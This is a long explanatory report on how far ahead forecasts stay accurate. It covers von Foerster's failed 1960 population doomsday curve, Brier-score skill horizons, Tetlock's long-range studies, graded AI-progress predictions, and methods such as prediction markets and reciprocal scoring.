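One could also have seen in 1960 that the curve had to fail before its final date. Demographers objected at the time that the population can't double in less than the nine months a baby takes to develop. The curve doubles that fast only in its last year and a half, so this objection rules out little of the forecast. A limit on births rules out much more. The curve's growth rate in any year is k divided by the years left. Suppose births never exceed 55 per 1,000 people a year, which is close to the highest national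 rates on record. Even if nobody died, the population could then grow by at most 5.5 per cent a year. The curve passes that rate in late 2008, at about 10 billion people, so a reader could have ruled out its last 18 years without knowing anything about future birth control.

### Projection, forecast and joke

The critics used words such as "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and von Foerster replied seriously. A bibliography by the cybernetician Stuart Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists the replies, including one from April 1962 titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". If the curve was only a projection, a different population in 2026 doesn't refute it.

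The 1960 paper gives this defence some support. Its subtitle makes the infinite population depend on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years, and that condition failed. On that reading, the paper correctly calculates what would have happened if the pattern had continued. But the paper also states that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and it expresses considerable confidence that technology will keep feeding everyone for at least three more generations. Those statements are forecasts, so readers had good reason to treat the paper as one.

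Many readers took the equation at face value, and textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography usually cited it that way. In 1963 a witness from the chemical industry cited it to a Canadian parliamentary committee as a reason for using pesticides. Such models are still easily mistaken for forecasts. A 2026 paper by the physicists Alessio Zaccone and Kostya Trachenko revisits the 1960 scenario with a new model. Zaccone stressed that "this is not a forecast", but Gizmodo ran his words under the headline *The Global Population Could Crash by 2064, New Model Suggests*.

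The exact day was partly a joke, since 13 November 2026 is a Friday the thirteenth and would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday. The least-squares fit gave 2026.87, which falls in the middle of November, but two decimal places of a year fix a date only to within about four days, and the stated error was 5.5 years. The fit therefore gave only a rough year, and von Foerster seems to have chosen the day himself.

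It is harder to tell how he meant the rest. MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, which draws on his papers, describes a man who had trained as a magician and never stepped out of his role. Von Foerster and his coauthors had first planned to have humanity "choke" to death, but settled on squeezing, which is funnier. When *Science* sent him a letter that he took for an attack, he wrote a withering rebuttal, then learned at the last moment that the letter was itself a joke and hurried to revise his answer. But he also told a woman who had written to him about unwanted pregnancies that he agreed with her entirely, and promised to use what influence he had. He most likely intended a serious warning about population growth in comic form, so a forecaster should probably take the year seriously but not the day.

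Nobody has shown that the 1960 paper helped to prevent what it warned of by changing how many children people had, and Ediev's account of the fall in births doesn't rely on such an effect. *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (Hindustan Times, 2026), which reports on a conference held in Vienna to mark the day, gives better examples of warnings that helped to prevent what they described, such as those about the ozone layer that led to international action.

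The economist Javier Birchenall, writing in *Science* for the anniversary, found no fault with the mathematics. In the passages that Tiroler Tageszeitung quotes, he says the mistake was to treat temporary demographic changes as timeless universal laws. If Japan's natural decline of 0.77 per cent a year were a universal trend, he wrote, the planet would be empty on 5 May 3108. A steady decline at that rate would leave about two million people in 3108, so the date must rest on some further assumption. He meant the example as a warning to people who now extrapolate falling birth rates, and he extended it to AI, where current rates of progress may be real and important without leading to endless acceleration.

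### Refitting the curve

Later studies support the hyperbolic law over a few centuries, rather than the two thousand years in the 1960 paper. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko used figures from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that population at first grew exponentially, multiplying by e about every 3,000 years, and that growth then gradually became faster than exponential. It followed the hyperbola N = C/(tₛ − t) only from around 1700, with an extrapolated singularity in 2030. Ediev likewise sees an extraordinarily good fit from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century.

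Yakovenko's date of 2030 is not a reason to expect anything to happen that year. A hyperbola that passes through 3 billion people in 1960 and reaches infinity in 2030 gives 30 billion for 2023, when the actual population was about 8 billion. The date can only describe where earlier population data were heading. 2030 is also the last year in Vinge's range for superhuman intelligence, but neither date supports the other, because Yakovenko's comes from population counts and Vinge's from trends in computer hardware.

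People have fitted other quantities in this way. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), by David Roodman, models the output of the whole world economy since 10,000 BC. Its equation contains the same kind of feedback, in which a larger economy can grow faster, but it also includes chance. The 1960 fit assumes that departures from the curve have no effect on later growth, whereas in Roodman's model a plague or a boom changes everything after it. The difference matters a great deal near a blow-up. If a disaster had killed a tenth of humanity in 1960, the 1960 equation itself would have put doomsday about seven years later, which is more than its stated margin of error.

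Roodman's model includes chance, so it produces a spread of dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047. He didn't expect an actual infinity, and took the result mainly as a sign that steady growth may be less stable than it looks. His model is more credible than a single curve with a single date, but it too relies on feedback that operated in the past. World output grew by about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s but by nearer 3 per cent in recent decades, and Nordhaus's 2021 tests mostly failed to find the acceleration that the model requires.

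### Whether machines could restart the feedback

Falling birth rates broke the population curve, but they may not have permanently stopped the process behind it. The blogger Scott Alexander argued this in an essay on SSC Podcast (2019), which he labelled very speculative and based on a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. On this account, for most of history more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food kept more people alive. The loop failed around 1960, when richer people began to have fewer children. Extra income today goes to things like holidays and larger kitchens, whereas an extra harvest in 1700 led to more children, some of whom grew up to invent things.

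If machines could do research, extra income could again lead to more researchers, through building machines rather than raising children. A company could spend spare money on more of these machines, earn more from their discoveries, and build still more. Growth might then speed up as it did before 1960.

Ediev gives the first half of the argument some support. He thinks the old curve may have fit closely because of a real feedback, in which larger populations produced more knowledge and knowledge improved survival. But the fit can't establish this, because many different causes could produce the same curve. The second half has two further conditions. Machines must take over enough of the research that the remaining human work doesn't limit its pace, and each round of discoveries must be large enough to make the next round bigger. Cunningham and colleagues tested something close to the second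 condition when they tried to measure self-sustaining acceleration in AI research. Their rough estimate fell below the threshold but didn't settle the matter.

Even if Alexander is right, that doesn't support the 2026 date. A new loop would have its own constants, which nobody could estimate from the history of human births. It also wouldn't have to increase the population, so a ministry might see national income soar while the number of drivers stayed the same.

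### What the failure refutes

The 1960 curve was wrong as a forecast, and its failure counts against anyone who fits a hyperbola to history and predicts the year in which it becomes infinite. The date was unreliable even though the curve fit the data closely, had an explanation behind it, and agreed with new data for thirty years.

The failure is no evidence about whether machines will exceed human intelligence or what would follow if they did. The equation has no term for machines, and it failed because people chose to have fewer children. They would have been about as likely to do so whether or not a superhuman machine was coming. The likelihood ratio in the ministry's calculation is therefore close to 1, so if the ministry gave a singularity within thirty years a 10 per cent chance on 12 November 2026, it should have given it the same chance on the 14th. Vinge's claim doesn't require anything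 to become infinite, and the ministry would have to judge it on other evidence.

### What a forecaster could have seen in 1975 and 1990

In 1975 the world had 4.1 billion people, while the curve gave 3.6 billion, so someone who checked it by comparing totals would have become more worried. That year *Science* published a note by James Serrin, "Is Doomsday on Target?", and in 1987 it published one by Umpleby, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

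A population that is ahead of the curve can stay ahead for years after its growth slows, so the growth rate gives an earlier warning than the total. Between 1960 and 1975 the population grew by about 2 per cent a year, faster than the 1.7 per cent that the curve needed. A forecaster in 1975 would have had to look at single years to suspect that the growth rate had peaked, and those figures were uncertain. The limit on births was then the better argument against the curve.

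By 1990 population growth was clearly too slow to follow the curve. It had averaged less than 1.8 per cent a year over the previous fifteen years, while the curve implied an average of about 2.25 per cent, rising to 2.7 per cent in 1990. The total population was still 6 per cent above the curve, but that gap closed within about five years.

The forecaster could also have recalculated the date. Since 1/N should fall in a straight line, any two population figures give the date when it would reach zero. The figures for 1960 and 1975 put doomsday before 2020, those for 1975 and 1990 put it at about 2040, and those for 1990 and 2000 at about 2066. For every year between 1975 and 2000, the predicted date moved about two years later.

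## Measure how far ahead forecasts have been accurate

The 1960 curve gave good population figures for more than thirty years and absurd ones after that, and nobody could have told from the curve alone when to stop trusting it. To estimate this prediction horizon, a forecaster has to compare many earlier forecasts, made in a similar way about similar things, with what happened.

The ministry needs that estimate whatever it thinks of the singularity. If traffic forecasts lose their value after fifteen years, a singularity in year 25 would not make the 30-year outlook any less useful. The colleague's objection matters only for years in which the forecasts would otherwise have been useful.

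### Skill by time ahead

The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Collect every forecast that gave a probability and whose date has passed, including the embarrassing ones.
2. Group them by time ahead, for example one, five, ten and twenty years.
3. For each group, work out the Brier score, the average of (f − x)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.
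4. Score a baseline on the same questions, such as always giving the event's past frequency, and calculate skill = 1 − score / baseline score.
5. Find the time ahead at which skill reaches zero.

Suppose traffic on a bridge falls in one year out of ten, and the ministry has 130 forecasts, all made five years ahead, of whether it would fall on a particular bridge in a particular year. It fell in 13 cases. A clerk who always said 10 per cent would score 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1², or 0.09. A forecaster with the same score would have no skill. The ministry's forecaster said 40 per cent in 30 cases, and traffic fell in 12 of them. In the other 100 cases the forecaster said 1 per cent, and traffic fell once. Those forecasts score 0.063, so their skill is 1 − 0.063/0.09, or 0.3.

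Repeating the calculation for other times ahead might give these invented results:

| Years ahead | Forecaster's score | Baseline score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.081 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 15 | 0.090 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.099 | 0.09 | −0.1 |

The prediction horizon here is fifteen years. At twenty years, the ministry would do better to use the clerk's 10 per cent than the forecaster's estimate.

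The baseline score stays the same in this table because each question covers a single year. It changes when a question asks whether something will happen before a given date. An event with a 1 per cent chance each year has about a 5 per cent chance of happening within five years and a 22 per cent chance within 25, so the baseline score rises from about 0.05 to 0.17. Forecasters' scores will normally get worse over the same range because the questions are harder, so we can tell whether forecasters have lost skill only by comparing their scores with the baseline.

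Traffic outlooks usually give a number of vehicles instead of a probability. The same procedure works if the average squared error replaces the Brier score, with last year's traffic or growth as the baseline.

### Tetlock's political forecasters

The best-known scores for political forecasts come from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The questions covered such things as elections, defence spending and economic growth, mostly one to five years ahead. *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that 284 experts made 27,450 predictions and did no better than random guessing, which is how many people remember the study.

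Tetlock himself denies having shown that experts were no better than chance. He reported that they had trouble beating simple extrapolation from past frequencies or well-educated people from other fields. But in a later book he wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Luke Muehlhauser looked up the scores behind that remark for a 2019 Open Philanthropy review, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, and found a smaller decline than he had expected. Experts' probabilities accounted for about 16 per cent of the variation in outcomes on forecasts of one or two years, and about 13 per cent on longer ones, usually three to five years. Accuracy was low to begin with and fell slightly, but not to zero.

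The 2005 book had almost no results for forecasts of ten years or more, because few had come due. Tetlock had asked small groups some questions about the next 25 years in 1988 and 1997, and by 2022 he could score their answers. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) deliberately chose things that change slowly. One set of questions was about whether particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and back the claim with a test explosion, and the other was about whether particular borders would change through secession, force or negotiation.

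The baseline assigned every country the same probability, equal to the actual frequency of such events over the period. No forecaster in 1988 or 1997 could have known that frequency, so the baseline had an unfair advantage. The skill figures below are calculated from the published scores, which have only two decimal places.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: baseline score | Nuclear: experts' skill | Nuclear: others' skill | Borders: baseline score | Borders: skill of experts and others |
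|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The nuclear experts still had considerable skill after 25 years. On average, they gave a 72 per cent chance to the countries that went nuclear in that time and 9 per cent to those that did not, while the other forecasters gave 52 and 13 per cent. The five-year figures for nuclear status mean very little, because the event happened in only one of the 42 questions and rounding could easily turn a small positive skill into zero.

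Expertise gave no advantage in forecasting borders, and skill fell from about 0.36 at ten years to 0.12 at 25. A straight line through those two points reaches zero at about 33 years. This is a very rough estimate of a prediction horizon for borders, because the published scores are rounded, which could put the figure anywhere from 31 to 43 years, and skill may not decline in a straight line.

Tetlock and colleagues also extrapolated their results beyond 25 years by fitting a curve to the scores. On that curve, forecasts about borders become as bad as always answering 50 per cent shortly after year 50, while the nuclear experts' forecasts are still better than that at year 100. But 50 per cent is a poor guess for events that rarely happen. For borders at 25 years, predicting the base rate scored 0.17, which is better than the 0.25 for always answering 50 per cent. A forecaster can therefore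 do worse than the base rate for decades while still doing better than always answering 50 per cent.

The study also shows where the nuclear experts' advantage came from. When the baseline is the event's actual frequency p, the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error + p(1 − p) − discrimination

Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities differ from actual frequencies, as when events given a 40 per cent chance happen 60 per cent of the time. Discrimination measures how well a forecaster separates events that will happen from those that won't. (The paper calls this resolution, a word this report uses for the settling of a question.) Both groups had very small calibration errors on the nuclear questions, 0.002 for experts and 0.003 for the others. The experts discriminated better, scoring 0.046 against 0.023. They knew which countries to worry about,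 and one of them wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away.

Sceptics can fairly object that the questions were easy. The list of possible nuclear powers included Sweden and Brazil, and anyone who read a newspaper could give those a probability near zero. Tetlock and his colleagues reply that the experts still did better than the others when only the three countries that went nuclear were counted. This answers the objection that experts gained only on the easy questions, but Tetlock also chose slow-moving subjects in what he and his colleagues call a placid period. They present the result as proof that skill at 25 years is possible, and it supports no stronger claim.

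How far ahead forecasts stay accurate also depends on who makes them. Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project asked mostly about events one to six months away. According to figures from Open Philanthropy, when a question had 375 days left, ordinary participants were on the right side of 50 per cent about as often as chance. The project's best performers, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, did much better than chance at that distance and about as well as they did at 125 days. A ministry that measures how far ahead its own staff can forecast may therefore learn little about how far ahead a better team could.

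### Why old forecasts teach so little

In his review, Muehlhauser looked for evidence on the accuracy of forecasts of ten years or more and found hardly any he could use. The question mattered to his employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, because it makes such forecasts when it decides what to fund.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964 someone predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. A 1980 prediction that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000 is precise but hard to check, because the count depends on where each city's boundary is drawn. Few forecasters stated a probability, and few exercises allowed any comparison with a baseline. The review found no sign that anyone connected with even the most prominent studies had later checked the forecasts, so the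 forecasters had little reason to care about being right.

Scoring can go wrong even when the wording is clear. A new study of old forecasts, paid for by Open Philanthropy, treated each forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a certain year. In 1975 a forecaster said that three sites would each have a particular set of deep-space antennas in 1985. All three did, but because the antennas had been there since 1972, the study marked the forecast as wrong by thirteen years. In 1978 another forecaster expected 55.2 per cent of Canadian women of working age to be in registered employment in 1990. The true figure was 58.5 per cent, which most people would call close, but the study marked the forecast as a failure because the share had already reached 55 per cent in 1985.

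The dispute over famous futurists involves similar choices. In a 2022 essay titled "The track record of futurists seems … fine", Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, relied on the research firm Arb Research, which had graded predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The software engineer Dan Luu graded a different group of well-known futurists that year and reached a much harsher verdict. Karnofsky and Luu disagreed partly about how generously to read loosely worded predictions.

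Even if people agreed on what share of a futurist's predictions came true, that share would not give a prediction horizon, because it depends on how hard the predictions were. Predicting that cars would still exist takes far less skill than predicting the year of the first Moon landing. Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether a forecaster was good or picked easy questions.

A prediction can also change as people repeat it. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly telling a machine from a person after five minutes of conversation, which means the machine would fool the questioner at least 30 per cent of the time. The *Communications of the ACM* article instead gives the machine a 70 per cent chance of fooling a human. Anyone scoring that version would be testing a much stronger claim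 than Turing made.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

The largest early study of AI predictions, *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), shows how much a researcher can learn from forecasts that cannot be scored. It used a collection of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human mental abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of any range.

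The experts' dates often differed by fifty years. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 placed human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after the prediction, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. Fifteen predictions had already failed, most of them made before the slump in AI research in the 1980s and 1990s, and the times from prediction to predicted date were similarly spread in this group. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing to forecasts of the date, and that anyone who gives one should admit much more uncertainty.

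They also tested the popular joke that people who work on AI expect it to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of 55 predictors whose lifespan they could estimate, only twelve gave a date within five years of their expected death, so there was little support for the joke.

The disagreement among experts is strong evidence that most of them were wrong, because human-level AI can appear for the first time only once. The resemblance between expert and non-expert forecasts is weaker evidence. Journalists may repeat what experts tell them, which would produce the same waiting times even if the experts knew something. The resemblance to failed predictions is also weaker evidence, because someone who says every year that human-level AI is twenty years away will be wrong many times and then, if it ever arrives, right once. The correct prediction would give the same waiting time as the wrong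 ones, so the waiting time can't be used to identify it.

Most of these predictions had no probability attached, and 80 of the 95 dates had not yet failed, so nobody could calculate the forecasters' skill. The paper's explanation of why experts should do badly may be more useful. People develop good judgment when they repeat a task and quickly find out whether they were right. A person who predicts human-level AI does it rarely and may wait decades for an answer. Armstrong and Sotala suggest making interim predictions, which would give the forecaster some feedback.

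### AI forecasts that came due in 2025 and 2026

AI forecasters have since begun to make such interim predictions, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to show how well people forecast AI a few months to a few years ahead. Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress.

The most detailed test comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence within a few years. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, compared its first months with what happened and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

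| Measure | AI 2027's prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, by mid-2025 | 85 per cent | 74.5 per cent |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |

The best score on the software test was 72 per cent when *AI 2027* came out. A forecast of no change would have missed the mid-2025 result by 2.5 points, while *AI 2027* missed it by 10.5. The scenario therefore had negative skill on this question only a few months ahead. On revenue, which was growing very fast, a forecast of no change would have done much worse than the scenario, so a single prediction horizon for "AI progress" would hide the difference between the two questions.

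The overall figure of 65 per cent depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, which mostly grew on schedule, so counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category because they thought computing power was less informative about the pace of AI. Their reason is sensible, but they were grading their own forecasts and chose the method when they already knew the results. The choice would have been more convincing if they had made it in 2025.

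Two other grades depend on what counts as the original forecast. Progress on METR's measure of how long a task AI systems can complete ran at 66 per cent of the pace on a graph that AI Futures Project published in 2025. That graph contained an error, and progress ran at 104 per cent of the pace on the corrected version. The grade for how much AI speeds up software research is low mainly because the group's starting estimate was too high. The group explained to a reader that it wrote the scenario before METR published a trial that found AI tools slowed some programmers down. It now thinks the speed-up in late 2025 was about what it had once assumed for the beginning of the year.

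A separate group of forecasters, who answered a survey about AI in 2025, also overestimated progress on the software test. They expected a top score of 88 per cent by the end of the year, and the actual figure was 81. Revenue was again underestimated, as they predicted about half of what the leading AI companies earned in total.

*2025 in AI predictions* collects and grades individuals' predictions for the year, several of which expected progress to be much faster than it was. One commentator gave a 60 per cent chance that a model in OpenAI's o-series would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous unsolved questions in mathematics, during 2025. None did, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.36, which is worse than a coin flip. Elon Musk predicted that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human within a year. He gave no probability that could be scored in this way, so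 the grader could only call the prediction mostly false.

At least one panel of experts seems to have made the opposite error and expected too little progress. *Introducing LEAP* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's three-year survey of AI experts and superforecasters. In 2026, the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that recent results on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) suggested the survey's median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Because *AI 2027* forecast too much progress on one benchmark in 2025 and the panel forecast too little on benchmarks in general, forecasters can't fix the problem by always adjusting AI forecasts in one direction. Expertise may not help much either. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters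 were about equally accurate on the 38 questions already resolved.

### When the ruler is too short

METR measures the length of tasks that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR calls this a time horizon, which is unrelated to a prediction horizon. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks.

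To measure a model's horizon, a test needs some tasks that the model fails. If the longest tasks take a person about two working days and the model completes nearly all of them, the result shows that its horizon is long but not whether it is 20 hours or 200. METR addresses this by building longer tasks, which is slow and expensive because skilled people have to do them first.

The limit affects existing forecasts. AI Futures Project calculated that if AI progressed at the speed of *AI 2027*, then by the end of 2026 systems would complete tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, 80 per cent of the time. METR's tasks can't confirm a figure that high by then, but they could refute it if the best systems failed many tasks of a few hours. Anyone who scored only the forecasts that METR could settle would therefore mostly be counting failures. A careful forecaster would say in advance what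 happens if results go beyond the measure's range, for example by naming a second test or agreeing to cancel the question.

### How the record can mislead

The forecasts people remember are often the ones that succeeded. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a blog post describing the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* later said "He got it all right", then listed some misses. He expected American limits on chip exports to China in 2024, but they came in 2022, and an AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years sooner than he expected. The post was a remarkable forecast. But if a thousand people each answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, one of them would probably get all ten right, and readers would then pay attention to that person's next forecasts. A fair estimate of Kokotajlo's skill would therefore use the forecasts he made after people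 began to watch him. Some of these are in *AI 2027*, whose record so far is mixed.

Scoring questions as soon as they are answered creates a less obvious bias. Suppose someone gives a 90 per cent chance to each of 100 events happening by 2035, and 15 have happened by 2026. Those 15 can already be scored as yes, but the others can't be scored as no until 2035 unless they become impossible. On the 15 alone, the forecaster gets an excellent Brier score of 0.01. If 30 of the events have happened by 2035, the full score will be 0.57, far worse than the 0.25 earned by giving every event a 50 per cent chance. To avoid this bias, a scorer should leave every question out until its date has passed, even if the answer came early.

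The forecasts that have been scored are also selected by how far ahead they look. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of the questions on ForecastBench, a comparison of AI and human forecasters, have resolved, and that most of those had the shortest time to run. Good Judgment has an interest in how people read the results, because it sells the forecasts of superforecasters, who lead the comparison. But the point is correct for any new record. After one year, a forecaster's results include only forecasts of a year or less, and there are no results for thirty-year forecasts until thirty years have passed.

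Small samples make skill look more certain than it is. In the ministry's archive of 130 forecasts, skill was 0.3. If the cases were independent, chance would typically move that figure by about 0.14 in either direction, so the ministry could be only fairly confident that its forecaster had any skill. With 42 forecasts, the number of nuclear questions in Tetlock's study, chance would move it by about 0.25. Real cases are rarely independent, which increases the uncertainty. The five nuclear events in that study came from only three countries, because two of the countries appeared in both years' lists, and Pakistan's tests in 1998 followed India's. Thirteen people, four of them experts, took part in 1988, and 34 people took part in 1997.

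In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety interview programme AXRP, Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working things out in detail is valuable even when a particular story is unlikely. A detailed scenario will therefore contain more errors than a cautious one by an equally good forecaster. The remedy is to score each statement separately against a baseline. When an organisation's forecast is too vague to score, others can sometimes make it more precise. For example, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposed an exact test for Anthropic's prediction that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027, and gave it a probability of about 6 per cent on that test. Once the date passes, readers can score Redwood's probability, but they can judge Anthropic by the test only if they accept that it matches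 what the company meant.

### From calm years to a break

A forecast horizon measured over past years describes those years and may not hold in later ones. In his *Communications of the ACM* article, Peter Denning explains that a tested model works as long as the patterns it relies on keep recurring, and that these patterns are more likely to hold for a short time than a long one. Hendry and Mizon's work on Japanese exports showed how suddenly such a pattern can fail.

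Tetlock and colleagues calculated how a nuclear war would have changed their own results. In 1997 their nuclear experts gave an average chance of 5 per cent that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13 per cent. Nobody used one, so over the ten-year and 25-year questions together the experts scored 0.01 and the others 0.06, where lower is better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the same forecasts would have given the experts the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73. A forecaster's good record in quiet decades may therefore come partly from ignoring a danger that didn't materialise. The experts may well have been right that the danger was small, but one run of history isn't enough to show it.

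A forecaster's skill score can stay the same after a break even though the forecasts have become useless, because the break makes the baseline less accurate too. Suppose an event that used to happen 10 per cent of the time starts happening half the time, and nobody notices. The old baseline of 10 per cent now scores 0.41. A forecaster who always says 30 per cent scores 0.29, which gives a skill of about 0.3, the same as the ministry's forecaster had in calm years. Yet someone who knew nothing and always said 50 per cent would do better, scoring 0.25. After a suspected break, a forecaster should therefore compare new forecasts with a constant 50 per cent forecast and a baseline drawn from recent data, as well as with the old baseline.

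The old record is still useful. Tetlock and colleagues argue that giving a good record no weight requires certainty that a sudden change has made the past uninformative. Someone who thinks a singularity has a 10 per cent chance of arriving within thirty years doesn't have that certainty, and should still use the measured horizon for the 90 per cent chance that it doesn't arrive by then.

The ministry can also look in its archive for sudden disruptions to traffic. Forecasts made before 2020 for the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic would have failed badly in many places. The ministry could score these separately and count how many years passed before new forecasts beat the baseline again. This would show how much the pandemic disrupted forecasting and for how long, but the pandemic left the roads, the vehicles and most of the drivers in place, and a singularity might leave less of that intact.

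## Ask for judgments that cannot be scored in time

A ministry can score a five-year traffic forecast after five years. If it asks how likely a singularity is by 2056, the answer may come decades after it has decided what to build, when most of the forecasters have retired. Some catastrophes would leave nobody to score the forecasts. People still have to judge such risks, but forecasters who don't expect to be scored have less reason to work hard or report their views honestly. Researchers have tried several substitutes for a score, but each rewards something slightly different from accuracy.

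### Bets that pay out in worthless money

The obvious substitute is a bet on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay, say, £1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract trades at 30p, people usually take the event to have a 30 per cent chance. Anyone who thought the chance was higher could expect to profit by buying, which would push the price up.

This reading assumes that a pound is worth the same whether or not the event happens. Nobody could spend the winnings from a contract on human extinction, so it is worth nothing even to a buyer who is sure that extinction is coming. Its price should be close to zero however great the danger is. For milder events, and leaving interest aside, traders should settle on roughly

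price = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

where p is the probability they give the event, a is what an extra pound would be worth to them if it happened, and b is what it would be worth if it didn't. If p is 10 per cent and a equals b, the price is 10p. If a pound is worth a tenth as much after the event, perhaps because the currency has collapsed or machines have made most goods nearly free, the price falls to 1.1p. If a pound is worth twice as much, perhaps because people have lost their wages and live on savings, the price rises to 18p. To recover the 10 per cent from the price, the ministry would have to know what money will be worth after a singularity, and its colleague says that nobody can know such things.

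A distant settlement date distorts a contract's price even when money keeps its value. Suppose a contract on a catastrophe by 2100 trades at 10p, and an investor is sure that the true chance is far lower. She can buy the opposite contract for 90p and, if she is right, collect £1 in 2100, a return of about 0.14 per cent a year. Unless the market pays interest on her stake, she would earn more from a savings account, so she doesn't trade and the price stays too high.

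Winnings from a bet on catastrophe would be useless after the catastrophe, so the person who doubts it can pay first. The one who expects it takes £100 now and promises to repay £200 in ten years if it hasn't happened. This is a loan at about 7 per cent a year. If a bank would lend the same £100 at 3 per cent, the borrower would owe only £134, and the catastrophe would cancel that debt too, so even someone certain of doom should borrow from the bank instead. The lender's willingness is also weak evidence of what they believe, because a catastrophe would wipe out the savings account where they might otherwise have put the money.

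Markets work better on near-term events after which money will still have value. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* proposes conditional forecasts for cases where a market can't converge on decent forecasts, such as very long-run questions. But conditional forecasts are easy to misread, as Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) show in *Reciprocal Scoring*, using mask mandates during COVID-19 as an example. Governments are more likely to make masks compulsory when an epidemic is severe, so forecasters may expect more deaths if a mandate passes than if it doesn't, even when they all believe that masks save lives. A better question is how many people would die if the government imposed the mandate immediately and nothing else changed. But nobody can observe what happens both with and without the mandate, so forecasters' answers to this question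 need to be rewarded in another way.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring supplies that reward in four steps.

1. Recruit forecasters with good records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate.
2. Ask both teams the same question, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century.
3. Let the members of each team share evidence and argue among themselves.
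4. Pay each forecaster according to how close their answer comes to the other team's median.

The organiser can pay everyone as soon as the answers are in. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the natural answer to agree on is the most accurate one. A forecaster who thinks the other team is careful and honest can therefore do no better than to be careful and honest too.

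If they don't expect that, the method can reward laziness. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who earn a prize only if their answers match. Each could do no work and answer that pandemics will kill nobody, do a quick search and answer 100 million people, or do serious modelling and answer 500 million. Any of these answers is stable once all three give it, because anyone who switches alone loses the prize. If everyone knows that one of the three always works hard, and expects careful forecasters to reach the same answer, only 500 million remains stable. The method therefore depends on the forecasters' reputations.

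It can also reward people for hiding what they know. To score well, someone who thinks the other team is too optimistic should copy its optimism, and someone who has read an important article in a rare language should ignore it if the other team probably hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams for this reason. If each of 50 people has a 10 per cent chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5 per cent. However, one person's discovery changes the team's median only if she convinces her colleagues.

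In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online. They asked ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices, and randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. In each group, five people would win $100.

| Who would win the prize | Median error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| The people closest to the actual outcomes | −0.53 |
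| The people closest to a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 |
| People drawn at random | −0.34 |

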